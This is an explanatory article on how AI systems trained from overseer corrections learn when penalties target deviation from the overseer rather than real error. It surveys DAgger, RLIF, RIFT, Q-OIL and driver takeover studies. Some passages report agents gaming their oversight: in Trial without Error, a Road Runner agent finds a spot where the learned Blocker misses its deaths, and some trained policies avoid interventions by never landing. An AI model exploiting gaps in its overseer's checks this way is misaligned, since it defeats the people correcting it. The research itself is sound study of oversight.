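# Penalizing deviation from the overseer versus penalizing actual error in AI training

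## What a correction measures

Many AI systems are trained by an overseer, either a person or another model, that watches them work and signals when they should have acted differently. This signal, called a correction, can be a hand on the steering wheel, a low rating for a written answer, or a label that contradicts the system's own. The training algorithm turns each correction into a number that it uses to make the corrected behavior rarer. Some corrections mark mistakes, while others mark actions that were fine but that the overseer would not have taken. If training punishes both alike, it removes strategies better than the overseer's along with the errors.

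Suppose a self-driving test car is on a narrow street with a safety driver at the wheel. Forty meters short of a parked delivery van, the car slows to walking pace and edges toward the center line, much earlier than most people would. The driver finds this odd and brakes. Nobody gets hurt, but there is no way to learn what would have happened otherwise. The log records a takeover whether the sensors had picked up a pair of feet under the van, so that slowing early was the best thing to do, or the software had misread a shadow and was about to leave its lane.

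When a safety driver intervenes, the only certain information is that the driver was unwilling to let the car carry on. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. This doesn't show the car how to drive well, and the car would do better to learn to stay out of that situation. A training signal should therefore record that something before the intervention was bad, rather than that the car should brake at that point, but even this is accurate only if something earlier was in fact bad.

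### Policies, values and distances

A policy is the rule a system uses to choose actions. For each state, such as what the car senses at a given instant, it gives a probability for each possible action. A reward is a number that scores each step of the task. Value functions give the expected total of future rewards, usually with later rewards discounted. $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected total from state $s$ if policy $\pi$ chooses every action, and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected total if the system takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows $\pi$ after that. A star marks the best possible policy, so $V^*(s)$ is the highest expected total that any policy can get from $s$.

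*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) distinguishes the two main ways to train a policy by the feedback they use. In reinforcement learning, the system tries actions, and training shifts the policy toward the ones that bring more reward. In imitation learning, an expert demonstrates the task, and training reduces the difference between the system's behavior and the demonstrations.

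A system trained only to copy recorded demonstrations can make one small mistake and reach a state the expert never visited. It has no example to follow there, so it is likely to make more mistakes. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that the resulting loss in performance relative to the expert can grow with the square of the task's length. Their remedy, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), first trains a policy on the expert's demonstrations. It then runs that policy, collects the action the expert would have taken in each state the policy reached, adds these labels to the dataset and trains again. This repeats for as many rounds as the expert is willing to label.

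KL divergence measures how far one policy lies from another. In a given state it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_a \pi(a)\,\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)},$$

which is zero when the two policies agree and grows quickly when $\pi$ favors actions to which $\pi_0$ gives almost no probability. The objective of KL-regularized reinforcement learning, as *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets it out, is the reward minus a multiple of this divergence from a fixed reference policy.

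### Deviation, true error and judged error

Deviation is the difference between the system's action and the overseer's. The crudest measure is 1 when the two actions differ and 0 when they match, and KL divergence is a smoother one. Computing deviation doesn't require knowing the consequences of either action.

The true error of an action is the value lost by taking it instead of the best available action, $V^*(s)-Q^*(s,a)$, regardless of who would have chosen it. If the best move near the van is worth 10 and slowing early is worth 9.5, slowing early has a true error of 0.5. If the correcting driver's own habit is worth 9, that habit has a larger error of 1. However, $V^*$ and $Q^*$ are unknown outside small or simulated problems.

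Judged error uses the overseer's own values instead. It is $V^o(s)-Q^o(s,a)$, where $V^o(s)$ is what the overseer expects from the action they had in mind and $Q^o(s,a)$ is what they expect from the system's action. It is negative when the overseer recognizes the system's action as an improvement, and it can be wrong if the overseer misjudges either action.

Luo and colleagues simulated two overseers, one that responds to judged error and one that responds to deviation. The first intervenes with high probability, such as 0.95, when a reference value function rates the expert's action above the system's by more than a margin $\delta$. The second, which they paired with DAgger as a baseline, intervenes when the system's action is further than a threshold from the expert's. Suppose a robot can grasp a cup equally well from the left or the right, and the expert favors the right. The value-based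 overseer will usually allow a grasp from the left, while the distance-based one will always stop it.

DAgger's training loss penalizes deviation from the expert. Ross and colleagues distinguish this loss, $\ell$, from the true cost of an action, $C(s,a)$, and minimize $\ell$ because the trainer may never observe $C$. They also show when this substitution is safe. If the learner disagrees with the expert in at most a share $\epsilon$ of the states it visits, and no single disagreement adds more than $u$ to the cost the expert would go on to incur, then over $T$ steps the learner's total cost exceeds the expert's by at most $uT\epsilon$. With 100 steps, 2% disagreement and $u=0.5$, that is at most 1 unit of cost. Low disagreement therefore limits the excess cost, but high disagreement does not imply a high excess cost, because a disagreement that adds no cost, or reduces it, counts toward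 $\epsilon$ as much as one that adds the full $u$.

*Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning* (2018) makes the same point algebraically. It starts with a general method that minimizes long-run cost. If the cost of an action is defined as its distance from the expert's action, the method becomes DAgger, and the expert is optimal by definition, with an expected future cost of zero that no learner can beat. If the costs are those of the actual task, the term in the performance bound that compares the learner with the expert can be negative, and the learner can outperform the expert.

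That general method is AggreVaTe. Ross and Bagnell (2014) introduced it in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* after noticing that DAgger weighs all disagreements with the expert equally. For example, a learner driving along the edge of a cliff might go straight over it in the first second. From then on the expert's only advice is to keep going straight, which is very easy to imitate, so the learner matches the expert almost perfectly for the rest of the episode.

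AggreVaTe collects costs instead of the action labels that DAgger collects. The learner acts until a random moment, tries some action, and hands control to the expert, and the trainer records the cost that the expert incurs from there. An action that the expert would never have chosen scores well if the expert does well after it. AggreVaTe therefore penalizes error rather than deviation, but it measures error by how well the expert would do afterward. Ross and Bagnell give an example where this measure misleads the learner. Two roads lead to the goal. The expert takes the shorter one, a narrow strip with a cliff on either side, and drives it quickly. The learner isn't capable of driving that road, though it could manage the longer, safer one. Because the expert's future cost is lower on the short road, the learner is trained to take it and eventually falls off. The expert's cost estimates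 are accurate for its own driving, but the learner will never be able to drive that well.

### Where the three costs part

In the table below, a "familiar" action is the kind the overseer takes or expects in such a state. A "right" action loses little or no value compared with the best one available.

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar** | Deviation low, true error low, judged error low. All three agree. | Deviation low, true error high. Judged error is low if the overseer shares the blind spot, and the mistake passes. |
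| **Unfamiliar** | Deviation high, true error low. Judged error depends on whether the overseer can see the merit. | Deviation high, true error high, judged error usually high. All three agree. |

If every action fell in the top left or bottom right cell, it would hardly matter which penalty a trainer used. A deviation penalty fails in the other two cells because it lets through mistakes the AI shares with the overseer and punishes the AI for discovering something the overseer missed. A penalty on judged error can do better in both, but only when the overseer knows enough to judge the action correctly.

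In *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot arm on three manipulation tasks and took over when they saw fit. Because the tasks were simulated, the researchers could train a strong reference policy for each one and use its value function as a stand-in for $Q^*$. The human's action scored higher than the robot's in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, depending on the participant. The remaining 30% to 48% were false corrections by this measure, because the robot's action was at least as good as the human's.

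Those figures need some care because the stand-in for $Q^*$ is itself a learned estimate. The participants also steered with a 3D mouse that gave them only part of the arm's range of motion, so a poor corrective action may reflect difficulty with the controls more than poor judgment. Luo and colleagues separate the two in their model because a person can be right that the robot is doing badly and still be unable to do the task. Nor do the participants seem to have been reacting to single actions. The robot's actions had nearly the same relative value when people stepped in as when they didn't; the difference was that progress had stalled or fallen just before the takeovers. Such a correction carries information about the last few seconds, so a training algorithm that attributes it to the last action alone will often pick the wrong one.

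Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, point out that a person's decision to intervene does not always match the robot's actual success or failure. They treat each correction as a comparison made by a hidden value function in the person's head. A correction shows that the person judged the corrected path better than what the robot was about to do, but it doesn't show whether that path was the best one. From 876 corrections by 120 people, they fit value functions that predicted fairly well what a person wanted and when the next intervention would come, including for people whose data the model had not seen. Corrections therefore carry a consistent signal of what people judge to be error, but inferring true error from that signal needs a separate argument.

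### The conformity threshold

A little algebra shows what this does to a system in training. Suppose the system collects the task's reward and also pays a penalty $c$ each time the overseer corrects it. In some state it has a familiar correct action $f$ and an unfamiliar correct action $u$. The overseer corrects the familiar one with probability $p_f$ and the unfamiliar one with probability $p_u$. A system that has learned all these quantities accurately picks the unfamiliar action only if

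$$Q(s,u)-c\,p_u \;>\; Q(s,f)-c\,p_f ,$$

which rearranges to

$$Q(s,u)-Q(s,f)\;>\;c\,(p_u-p_f).$$

The right-hand side is the conformity threshold, which is how much better an unfamiliar action must be than the familiar one before training favors it. With $c=1$, $p_u=0.4$ and $p_f=0.05$, the threshold is 0.35. If finishing the whole task is worth 1, a new way of doing a single step must add more than a third of the task's value. Most improvements are smaller than that, so the trained system will not include them.

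The trainer can lower the threshold by lowering $c$, but this also weakens the deterrent against real mistakes. Narrowing the gap between $p_u$ and $p_f$ lowers the threshold without weakening that deterrent. If the overseer corrects good actions equally often whether or not they look familiar, the threshold is zero at any $c$, even if the overseer makes many false corrections.

The method of Luo and colleagues has no task reward. The step before an intervention earns −1 and every other step earns 0. The values on the left of the inequality therefore vanish, leaving only a comparison of $p_u$ with $p_f$, and no gain in the task can offset a higher chance of correction. The unfamiliar action can still win if it prevents enough later corrections, because reinforcement learning also counts future rewards. In the numbers above, it would have to reduce the expected number of later corrections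 by more than 0.35. Whether good actions do that depends on the overseer, and Luo and colleagues explicitly assume that the choice of when to intervene tracks how poor the policy's behavior is.

### A worked example

In an invented example, an overseer watches 1,000 actions, of which 100 are unfamiliar and 900 are familiar. Of the unfamiliar actions, 30 are better than what the overseer would have done and 70 are worse. Of the familiar actions, 45 are wrong. The overseer flags 80% of the unfamiliar actions regardless of merit, 40% of the familiar errors and 2% of the familiar correct actions.

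| Kind of action | Number | Share flagged | Flagged | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar, better than the overseer's | 30 | 80% | 24 | 6 |
| Unfamiliar, worse | 70 | 80% | 56 | 14 |
| Familiar, wrong | 45 | 40% | 18 | 27 |
| Familiar, correct | 855 | 2% | about 17 | about 838 |
| All | 1,000 | | about 115 | about 885 |

The overseer raises about 115 flags, and 74 of them (about 64%) are on bad actions. It punishes 24 of the 30 better-than-overseer actions (80%) and passes 27 of the 45 familiar errors (60%). Someone who audited a sample of the flags would probably still conclude that the overseer was imperfect but useful. The audit could not reveal the missed errors, because the overseer never flagged them.

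Among the unfamiliar actions, the flags carry no information about merit, because 30% of the flagged ones are good, the same share as among all unfamiliar actions. The overseer has in effect reported which actions were unfamiliar, and the 64% comes mostly from unfamiliar actions usually being bad in this example.

With these rates and $c=1$, the threshold requires an unfamiliar improvement to beat a familiar correct action by more than 0.78. The improvement must even beat a familiar mistake by more than 0.4, because the overseer catches such mistakes only 40% of the time. If the margin is smaller, the system learns to prefer the mistake.

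### Why someone might penalize deviation anyway

The same example also supports the penalty. Of the 100 unfamiliar actions, 70 were worse than what the overseer would have done. If the overseer cannot tell which 70, the choice is between suppressing all 100 and allowing all 100. If each good action gains 0.1 and each bad one loses 0.1, suppressing them all avoids a net loss of 4. Allowing them all would be better only if each good action gained more than about 2.3 times what each bad one lost. If even one of the 70 is a catastrophe, no plausible gain from the other 30 would outweigh it. A deviation penalty is crude, but it doesn't require anyone to check the actions, so it can be used when there are too many to check.

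Penalizing deviation from the overseer can also guard against a flawed reward. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) observes that if the reward departs from what the designers want, even rarely, a system that optimizes it can end up in very bad states. The usual countermeasure is to keep the policy close to a trusted one, though the paper argues that this stops being reliable for advanced agents when the trusted policy is itself only a prediction of someone trustworthy. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) argues against each of six published arguments that a sufficiently advanced imitator of humans would threaten human extinction. On that view, closeness to human behavior is a safety property worth having even if it means losing some improvements.

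Arbital's *Against mimicry*, an essay from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's blog on AI control, explains the appeal of penalizing deviation from the overseer. A system that predicts what its user would do and does that "never does anything you wouldn't do," which rules out most catastrophes in a way that anyone can understand. Christiano then gives an example where this guarantee breaks. A person stacks blocks successfully 95% of the time, in about 3 seconds, and knocks the pile over the other 5%. A robot needs 10 seconds to stack them, but it can knock them over just as the human does. The robot's closest policy to the human in KL divergence is to fail every time. Always failing has a divergence of $\log 20$, about 3, because the human fails 5% of the time. Stacking slowly has infinite divergence because the human never does it. The penalty therefore ranks slow stacking last, even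 though it is correct and is what the user wants.

An overseer can easily see that a robot has stacked blocks, even if it works slowly. In an interview with the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, Christiano described a case where success is harder to recognize. An AI proposes a particle accelerator design and justifies it with a physics argument that no human can follow. The overseer can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse it, but refusing such designs as a rule means "permanently foreclosing some large space of possible things your AI could do." Refusing is a deviation penalty with a very large $c$, while approving applies no penalty. If the overseer can build a small prototype or run the design in a simulator they trust, they can test whether it works without understanding why.

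## Robots trained to avoid human interventions

In *Trial without Error* (2017), by Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, a person watched an AI learn three Atari games and blocked any move that would cause a catastrophe. The researchers chose what counted as a catastrophe, such as the AI shooting its own defensive barriers in *Space Invaders* or dying on the first level of *Road Runner*. The person saw each action before it reached the game and could replace it with a safe one, and the AI received a penalty for each action replaced. After about 4.5 hours, a classifier called the Blocker, which imitated the person's decisions, took over for the rest of training.

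The overseer's rule was to allow actions that were merely suboptimal. For example, a car in training may drive slowly but must never hit a pedestrian. The AI therefore receives no penalty for an odd but harmless action, as long as the overseer follows the rule. The AI caused no catastrophes in *Pong* or *Space Invaders*, and in *Road Runner* the death rate fell from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001.

Saunders and colleagues don't report a rate of false blocks, though they accepted false blocks to miss fewer catastrophes. The Blocker scores each action and stops those above a threshold. Their method starts with a very low threshold, which stops many harmless actions, and raises it until the AI can learn the game. One of their bans also ruled out a real *Space Invaders* strategy, which is to shoot a slit through a barrier and attack from behind it. The AI didn't seem to use this strategy, and the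 ban didn't hurt its scores.

*Road Runner* had the opposite problem. A player who dies at the right moment replays part of the first level, which earns more points than moving on. The Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the AI found another way at the very top of the screen, where the Blocker failed to detect that the AI was about to die. Spending twenty minutes fixing mislabeled frames and then retraining the Blocker cut the death rate by a factor of 20. So a learned overseer can allow a bad action, as well as block a good one, because the action is unfamiliar.

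In *Space Invaders*, after the person had blocked some shots at the left barrier, the AI stayed to the left of it, where it received no penalties. It avoided the other two barriers for so many episodes that the researchers estimated they would need 70 hours of oversight to collect enough examples there, so they started some episodes in the center or on the right. The AI also had to win the game, and staying on the left made that harder. In the methods that follow, avoiding corrections is the entire objective.

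### Interventions as the only reward

RLIF, the method of Luo and colleagues, works in rounds:

1. The robot acts while the overseer watches.
2. If the overseer intervenes, the step just before the intervention gets a reward of −1. Every other step gets 0.
3. The overseer may steer for a few steps before handing back control. These steps join the dataset, but the algorithm has no instruction to copy them.
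4. A reinforcement learning algorithm retrains the policy on all the data so far.

The algorithm also lowers the value of earlier steps that led to the intervention. With a discount of 0.99 per step, a state that reliably leads to the penalized step 20 steps later has a value of about −0.82. The robot can therefore learn to avoid such states well before the overseer would need to intervene.

RLIF can exceed the overseer's own skill because the reward doesn't depend on that skill. Someone who can't thread a needle can still see that a robot is about to miss the eye. In the simulations, Luo and colleagues gave each overseer one policy for steering and a separate value function for deciding when to intervene. The value-based overseer usually intervenes when that function assigns the overseer's action a higher value than the robot's by more than a margin $\delta$.

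Their theoretical guarantee has the same structure. If $\tilde\pi$ is the learned policy, then

$$V^*-V^{\tilde\pi}\;\le\;\min\{V^*-V^{\text{ref}},\;V^*-V^{\text{exp}}\}+\frac{\delta\epsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

Here $V^{\text{exp}}$ is the value of the policy the overseer acts on, $V^{\text{ref}}$ is the value of the policy the overseer judges by, $\gamma$ is the discount, and $\epsilon$ measures how often the learned policy disagrees with these two. The corresponding bound for DAgger, which trains the robot to copy the overseer's actions, contains only $V^*-V^{\text{exp}}$. If the best policy has a value of 100, the policy the overseer judges by has a value of 95, and the policy the overseer acts on has a value of 85, the first term is 5 for RLIF and 15 for DAgger. The proof assumes that the overseer intervenes according to value.

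The table gives the results for the weakest overseers. Scores are normalized so that 100 is expert level, except for the pen task, where they are success rates in percent. HG-DAgger is a variant of DAgger in which the overseer decides when to take over. In both DAgger columns, the overseer intervened when the robot's action was too far from the overseer's own.

| Task | Overseer's own level | RLIF, value-based interventions | RLIF, random interventions | HG-DAgger | DAgger | Copying the starting data |
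|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating a pen with a robot hand | about 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 | 9 | 54 |
| Two-legged walker | about 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 | 12 | 44 |
| One-legged hopper | about 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 | 20 | 65 |

A policy trained with an overseer that walks at 20% of expert level reached 103%. The gap between methods was smaller with stronger overseers. With the best walking overseer, a version of HG-DAgger with random interventions scored slightly higher than RLIF, 113 to 109, but the difference is within the error bars.

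The robots learned from expert demonstrations, which supplied the starting data, as well as from the weak overseer. Just copying the demonstrations beat the overseer on all three tasks, as the last column shows. The demonstrations may also explain why RLIF did fairly well on the hopper with random interventions. They contain no penalties, so even penalties scattered at random on the robot's own attempts make the demonstrated actions look better.

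The other source was the overseer's judgment. When Luo and colleagues replaced the value function behind the walker results with one trained on data from a 10% expert, the score under the 20% overseer fell from 103 to 34. Even under an overseer that could walk at 110%, it fell from 109 to 79. RLIF can make up for an overseer's bad actions much better than for its bad judgment.

A real operator also trained a robot arm this way, starting from five imperfect demonstrations. The arm learned to insert a peg with 1.5 mm of tolerance in 20 minutes and succeeded in all 20 trials. It also learned to unfold a cloth, with a 95% success rate. These results show that one person's timing was good enough to learn from, but not whether that person also stopped good but unusual movements.

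### An overseer who reacts to difference

If the overseer intervenes when an action is unfamiliar rather than when it is wrong, RLIF assigns a reward of −1 to the step before each unfamiliar action, good or bad, and trains the policy to collect as few of these penalties as possible. The overseer's judgment let the robot surpass the overseer's skill, but here that judgment carries no information about skill. Luo and colleagues didn't test RLIF with such an overseer. They used the distance-based overseer only with the DAgger baselines.

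*Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2023) compares the two triggers in a setup where a "teacher" policy guards a "student" policy. In one example, the student is stuck behind a slow car and tries to overtake, while the cautious teacher would keep following. If the teacher takes over whenever the student's choice differs from its own, no attempt to overtake succeeds, so the training data contain no successful examples.

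They prove that with the difference-based trigger, the return of the student and teacher driving together stays within a limited distance of the teacher's own return, above or below. With a value-based trigger, under which the teacher steps in only if it expects to do better by more than $\varepsilon$, the return has a lower bound but no such upper bound. The lower bound is $(1-\beta)\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ below the teacher's return, where $\beta$ is a weighted rate of intervention. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, $\beta=0.2$ and $\gamma=0.99$, that is 8 units. In the experiments, students trained with the value-based trigger earned higher rewards than their imperfect teachers.

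The value-based trigger is also limited, because the teacher values each action as if the teacher will drive from then on. If the teacher would abandon the overtaking maneuver halfway, it may rate swinging out to pass as worthless, even if the learner would complete the pass. AggreVaTe, described in the previous section, has the same weakness.

### The geometry of avoiding corrections

Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, ask which policies remain if a robot is trained only to avoid interventions. They study the simplest kind of intervention, an emergency stop that ends the attempt.

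They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. Written $d(s,a)$, these frequencies add up to 1. The frequencies that some policy can achieve form a polytope, a solid with flat sides and usually many dimensions. If the overseer stops action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $\phi(s,a)$, the policy's intervention rate is

$$\mathcal{I}(d)=\sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\,\phi(s,a).$$

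This is linear in $d$, and a linear function on a polytope always reaches its minimum on a face (a corner, an edge, a flat side or a higher-dimensional equivalent). The policies with the fewest interventions are exactly those on this face.

Suppose a robot in front of a cup can grasp it from the right, grasp it from the left, wait, or knock it over. Its policies, including random mixtures of the four, fill a tetrahedron with one pure choice at each corner. If an overseer stops the robot only when it is about to knock the cup over, the policies that avoid intervention form the triangular face whose corners are the two grasps and waiting, and the corrections give the robot no reason to grasp the cup rather than wait forever.

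In a simulated moon landing task, the programmed overseer stopped the lander whenever it descended too fast near the ground. RLIF trained policies that avoided these stops by staying away from the ground, so they never landed. In a running task called Half Cheetah, RLIF produced a policy that bounced up and down while creeping forward.

The more actions an overseer stops, the fewer policies avoid intervention entirely. Pronovost and colleagues note the extreme case, in which an optimal expert intervenes whenever the robot's action differs from the expert's own. Only the expert's policy then avoids all interventions. This would be true even if the expert weren't optimal.

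Let $o(s)$ be the action an overseer would take in state $s$, whether or not that action is good, and suppose the overseer intervenes whenever the robot does something else. A policy then has an intervention rate of zero if it chooses $o(s)$ in every state it reaches, and a rate above zero otherwise. A policy with a rate of zero starts where the overseer would and takes the same actions, so it reaches the same states with the same frequencies and is effectively the overseer's policy.

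An overseer who stops everything except a grasp from the right therefore leaves the robot only one corner of the tetrahedron, even if a grasp from the left is faster. If the overseer's policy is worth 9 and the best one is worth 10, a robot fully trained to avoid corrections ends up at 9. More data or a better algorithm would only make it reach 9 more reliably. Changing the size of the penalty doesn't change this either, because there is no task reward to weigh against it. Adding a task reward would bring back the conformity threshold and give the robot some chance of making large improvements. Small improvements are possible if the overseer tolerates small differences.

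Pronovost and colleagues measure how informative an overseer is by the largest difference in true reward between any two policies on the face. An overseer who stops everything unlike their own behavior counts as perfectly informative, because only one policy remains and the difference is zero. But the measure compares the remaining policies only with one another, so it doesn't show whether the overseer has excluded a better one. Their expert is optimal, so there is no better policy to exclude. They therefore count it as an advantage of learning from interventions that "intervening when the policy does something a human expert would not do" brings the robot closer to the expert.

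### A small penalty that breaks ties

For the lander's problem, where the overseer leaves too many policies, Pronovost and colleagues propose RIFT (Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning). It starts from a prior policy $\pi_0$, usually one trained to imitate demonstrations, and maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\Big(-\phi(s_t,a_t)-\omega\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(s_t)\big)\Big)\right].$$

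The second term is a deviation penalty with a very small weight, $\omega$, which was 0.001 for the lander. If some policy can avoid interventions entirely, then as $\omega$ approaches zero, RIFT provably chooses among the intervention-free policies as though each action earned a reward of $\log\pi_0(a\,|\,s)$. RLIF gives each action in those policies a reward of zero instead and favors only randomness.

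Suppose the prior policy grasps the cup from the right 50% of the time, grasps it from the left 20%, waits 10% and knocks it over 20%. If the overseer stops only the knocking over, RLIF chooses each of the three remaining actions a third of the time. RIFT keeps their original proportions, so it grasps from the right 62.5% of the time, grasps from the left 25% and waits 12.5%. If the overseer stops everything except the grasp from the right, both methods choose that grasp every time, and RIFT's prior can't restore the grasp from the left.

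In tests where a simulated overseer with near-perfect judgment intervened based on value, a lander trained with RIFT landed successfully 99% of the time, compared with 62% for RLIF. When the overseer reacted 32 steps late, RIFT stayed at 99% and RLIF fell to 1%.

Another test added false stops at random. When a good landing had an 80% chance of a false stop at some point, RIFT succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 47% for RLIF. When the chance was 99%, RIFT succeeded 61% of the time and RLIF 59%. As the conformity threshold would predict, random false stops give the robot no reason to prefer one harmless action over another. Pronovost and colleagues attribute most of the damage to attempts that ended too early for the robot to see what came next. They didn't test false stops that fall mainly on unfamiliar actions.

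The RIFT experiments did include an overseer that stopped the lander at descent speeds the expert normally uses. With RIFT, the lander learned to approach very slowly and, if the first attempt failed, circle back for a second, which neither the expert nor the prior policy had done. The overseer intervened when the lander exceeded a speed limit, so it didn't stop the lander for staying under that limit in an unfamiliar way. The small pull toward the prior policy didn't prevent the new behavior either.

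RIFT depends on the prior policy containing information about the task that the interventions don't provide. When Pronovost and colleagues built a prior policy from the intervention signal alone, it succeeded nearly half the time, and RIFT barely changed its success rate.

### When real people step in

The overseers in the RIFT experiments were all programs. The eight people in the study by Teegavarapu and colleagues were all familiar with steering robots remotely. Their 24 training runs, one for each person on each task, produced about 200,000 time steps, and people were in control for about 40,000 of them.

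The researchers measured the stalled progress that preceded takeovers by subtracting the estimated value of the state $k$ steps earlier from that of the current state. They then modeled the overseer as likely to intervene when this difference falls below a threshold. The best-fitting model used $k = 9$ and a threshold of −0.158. Because the threshold is negative, the modeled overseer is more likely to intervene after a clear setback than after a pause.

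The progress model predicts interventions only weakly. On held-out data, 17.5% of the moments it flagged were real interventions, and it caught 60.6% of all interventions. The corresponding figures were 11.4% and 44.9% for a rule based on single bad actions, and 8.4% on both measures for random guessing. The progress model was more useful for comparing training methods, ranking six of them in the same order as tests with real people did.

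People who took control often did little to help. On average, their corrective actions left the robot needing 3.16 times as many steps to finish as the best available action would have, compared with 1.91 times for full human demonstrations. During 83% of takeovers, the robot advanced more slowly than it would have under the reference policy, and during 30.1% it moved further from the goal.

Teegavarapu and colleagues also compared the human's actions with what the fully trained policy would do in the same states, and estimated that the policy's actions were worth at least as much. Since people and policies both succeeded about 70% to 80% of the time, the researchers think the two had often settled on different solutions, such as grasping an object from different sides. The estimate may favor the policy somewhat, because the value function used to score both also came from reinforcement learning.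 But if the explanation is right, treating each correction as the right answer would train the robot away from a solution that already works.

### Rewarding corrections without punishing the robot

The Q-OIL method gives the robot no penalty when a human takes over. It gives a small bonus $b$ to each action the human takes while in control, so that the robot tries similar actions itself. Ordinary reinforcement learning passes rewards back to the steps that led to them, so the robot could easily learn to get into trouble to collect the bonus.

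Q-OIL prevents this with two critics, which are learned estimates of $Q$. The task critic, $Q_{\text{TD}}$, learns from the task reward alone. The optimistic critic, $Q_{\text{Opt}}$, learns to predict

$$r_{\text{task}}+b+\gamma\,Q_{\text{TD}}(s',a')$$

for a human action, and the same without $b$ for a robot action. The policy follows the optimistic critic. Because the future term comes from the task critic, the bonus counts only for the action that earned it.

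With the paper's settings of $b=0.025$ and $\gamma=0.99$, a single critic would credit the start of a 20-step takeover with about 0.46 in bonuses, nearly half the reward of 1 for completing the task. Much of that credit would spread back to the mistake that prompted the takeover. With two critics, no action gains more than 0.025. In simulations, the two-critic version's success stayed stable as the bonus rose from 0.01 to 0.5, while a single-critic version deteriorated.

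The bonus also creates a tiny conformity threshold. The optimistic critic ranks the robot's own action above the human's if it is better by more than 0.025, and the effect fades as interventions become rarer in the data. Q-OIL also trains the policy to imitate human corrections, with a small fixed weight of about 0.1, and this influence doesn't fade in the same way.

Four people then supervised six methods on two simulated tasks, and Q-OIL learned best. RLIF failed to learn either task within the limits of 8,000 and 12,000 steps. It may have needed more time. Another possible reason is that RLIF penalizes the last step before a takeover, whereas people seem to react to progress over several steps. On three tasks with a real robot arm and one supervisor, Q-OIL's success rates were 10% to 50% higher than those of the other methods, and it required almost 30% less human effort.

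Teegavarapu and colleagues also used Q-OIL to improve a pretrained model that turns camera images and instructions into movements of two robot arms. The improved model put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 50% of 30 attempts, while the strongest competing method never finished the task. It poured coffee beans from a test tube successfully in 70% of 10 attempts, compared with the strongest competing method's 30%. Training for the backpack task took 17 takeovers instead of 36. Q-OIL's advantage was largest with weak overseers, and plain imitation was competitive when a simulated overseer corrected perfectly.

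### Stalled progress and unfamiliar actions

None of this shows how often people stop a robot because its behavior is unfamiliar. Teegavarapu and colleagues measured the quality of the robot's actions and its progress, but not how unusual the actions looked to the person watching. Their data are evidence against the idea that people react to single bad actions, but are compatible with people reacting partly to unfamiliar behavior, especially since the progress rule doesn't explain most of the timing.

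The two causes are also hard to separate in a robot that is still learning, because it often behaves strangely and makes no progress at the same time. A good but unfamiliar approach can look like a stall. For example, an arm that backs away from an object to grasp it from a better angle has made progress according to an accurate value function, but an observer who expected it to move closer may take over. The participants were there to step in when the robot was failing or making too little progress, so they may have been more patient with odd movements than an ordinary user would be.

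A direct test would compare takeover rates for actions that people commonly choose and actions that they rarely choose, when the actions and the robot's recent progress are equally good. The difference between the two rates would estimate $p_u-p_f$, the gap that sets the conformity threshold.

In some systems, the designers choose what triggers an intervention. *UniIntervene++* (2026) lets a learned agent decide when to intervene and keeps human takeover as a safety backstop. It describes an earlier method, ThriftyDAgger, whose interventions depend on novelty and risk. Novelty is a reasonable trigger for getting help, since a robot in an unfamiliar state may well need it. But if the trainer then applied RLIF's penalty of −1 for each intervention, the robot would be penalized for deviation whenever novelty triggered one.

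## Why drivers take over from automated cars, and how needless takeovers are filtered

Many cars on sale today have Level 2 automation, which means they steer, brake and accelerate by themselves while the driver watches the road and remains responsible for safety. The car can log a takeover each time the driver brakes, turns the wheel or switches the system off, so a fleet can collect far more corrections than any robotics laboratory can. Whether training on these corrections improves the software depends on why the drivers took over.

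### Drivers' own reasons

For *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, Nordhoff and De Winter (2023) interviewed 103 users of Tesla's Autopilot, meant mainly for highways, and FSD Beta, which also drove on city streets. Some had taken over even though they expected the car to do the right thing. One took over in corners because "it doesn't drive like me," although the car "probably would be able to make it through the corners safely." Another said the car usually acted correctly but later than they would have, and "I pretty much always take over at that point." A third driver braked before the car did about 80% of the time when traffic slowed suddenly, despite being "pretty sure it would stop." If these drivers were right about their cars, their takeovers were false corrections.

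Other drivers took over before the car made a mistake because they expected it to fail. One pressed the accelerator during left turns across oncoming traffic because waiting to see whether the car would get through the gap meant risking a crash. Nordhoff and De Winter note that some of these takeovers may have been unnecessary.

A takeover can be correct even if it turns out to be unnecessary. Suppose a takeover does 1 unit of harm by annoying the driver, and a crash does 10,000. Taking over then makes sense whenever the chance of a crash is above 1 in 10,000. If the chance is 1 in 100, 99 out of 100 takeovers prevent nothing, but the car's action still had a true error of about 100 units, because waiting for a bigger gap was safe. If the car had measured the gap precisely enough to reduce the chance to 1 in a million, the same takeover would be a false correction.

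Drivers also took over to avoid embarrassment. One switched FSD Beta off near a woman walking her dog because the car might make a clumsy turn in front of her, not because the driver feared it would hit them. Others didn't want to confuse or annoy the people behind them. These drivers were partly concerned with how the car looked to others, but a car that confuses other road users also creates a real risk.

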